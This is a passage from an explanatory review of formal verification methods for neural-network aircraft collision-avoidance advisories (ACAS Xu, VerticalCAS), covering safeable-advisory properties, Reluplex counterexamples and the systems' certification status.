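In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues chose ten level encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. They found all ten safe, even when the ownship's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. This is consistent with Bak and Tran's results, because the intruder in these ten encounters was at most about three times as fast as the ownship, whereas in the two worst level flights it was eight to ten times as fast.

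*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proves that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart for every starting position, but only for the simplified HorizontalCAS and its two fixed speeds. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly, when the two aircraft had equal speeds, and when the measured position could be off by 5%. A failed proof doesn't mean that an NMAC is possible, because this method also overestimates where the aircraft can go.

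Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, describe its properties as "only sanity checks" that ought to hold but do not guarantee safety over time.

### Properties that come from flight dynamics

A property about a single decision can be linked to collisions if it is derived from how aircraft move. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) did this for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. It built on the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues worked out for ACAS X tables.

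They call an advisory "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid an NMAC by then switching to one of the strongest climbs or descents. For instance, a climb towards an intruder just above may be safeable because a strong descent one second later would still take the ownship underneath it. The property requires that a network never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one is available.

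Suppose a network satisfies this everywhere. At the start, some advisory is safeable, so the network gives one. A second later, an escape still exists, so some advisory is again safeable and the network gives one again. This repeats every second, so the aircraft never have an NMAC as long as they behave as the model assumes. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties supports an argument like this.

A violation also means more than it does for those ten, because it shows that the network's advisory removed a guaranteed escape when another advisory would have kept one. An NMAC still isn't certain, because the calculation uses the worst-case aircraft motion within the allowed limits.

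To check these curved regions with Reluplex, the team replaced each curve with short line segments, drawn to make the unsafe side slightly larger, and cut the result into 42,032 pieces. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). In about two thirds of these, the network advised COC when it should have ordered a manoeuvre. One plot shows COC over a large area where the intruder is close and an NMAC is only seconds away, so a counterexample there directly indicates danger.

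Even so, some of the violations came from a requirement that was too strict. In places, the region where climbing is unsafe meets the region where descending is unsafe at a single point. To meet the requirement, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation of a table can be expected to do. The team proposed checking only situations in which at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves out the narrow zone around such points. This would remove many false alarms, but the network's behaviour in that zone would need a separate safety argument.

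### Have these networks ever flown?

ACAS Xu has flown, but none of the studies discussed here reports a flight in which the neural networks gave the advice. NASA tested the system on its unmanned aircraft Ikhana in 2014, two years before Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a neural network. In 2017 and 2018, Gopinath and colleagues and a related paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), said that the Federal Aviation Administration was "exploring" a version with 45 networks.

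The ACAS Xu standard, published in 2020 as DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe, describes a system based on tables. Clavière and colleagues explain that the standards group's system looks up its advisories in tables, and they present the networks as an alternative design. Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still treat neural compression as research and the table as the formal specification a network must match.

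The storage problem that led to the networks also remains. Christensen and colleagues estimate that even the reduced table needs at least 4 GB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. Their safety nets would use networks in flight and correct them with stored table entries.
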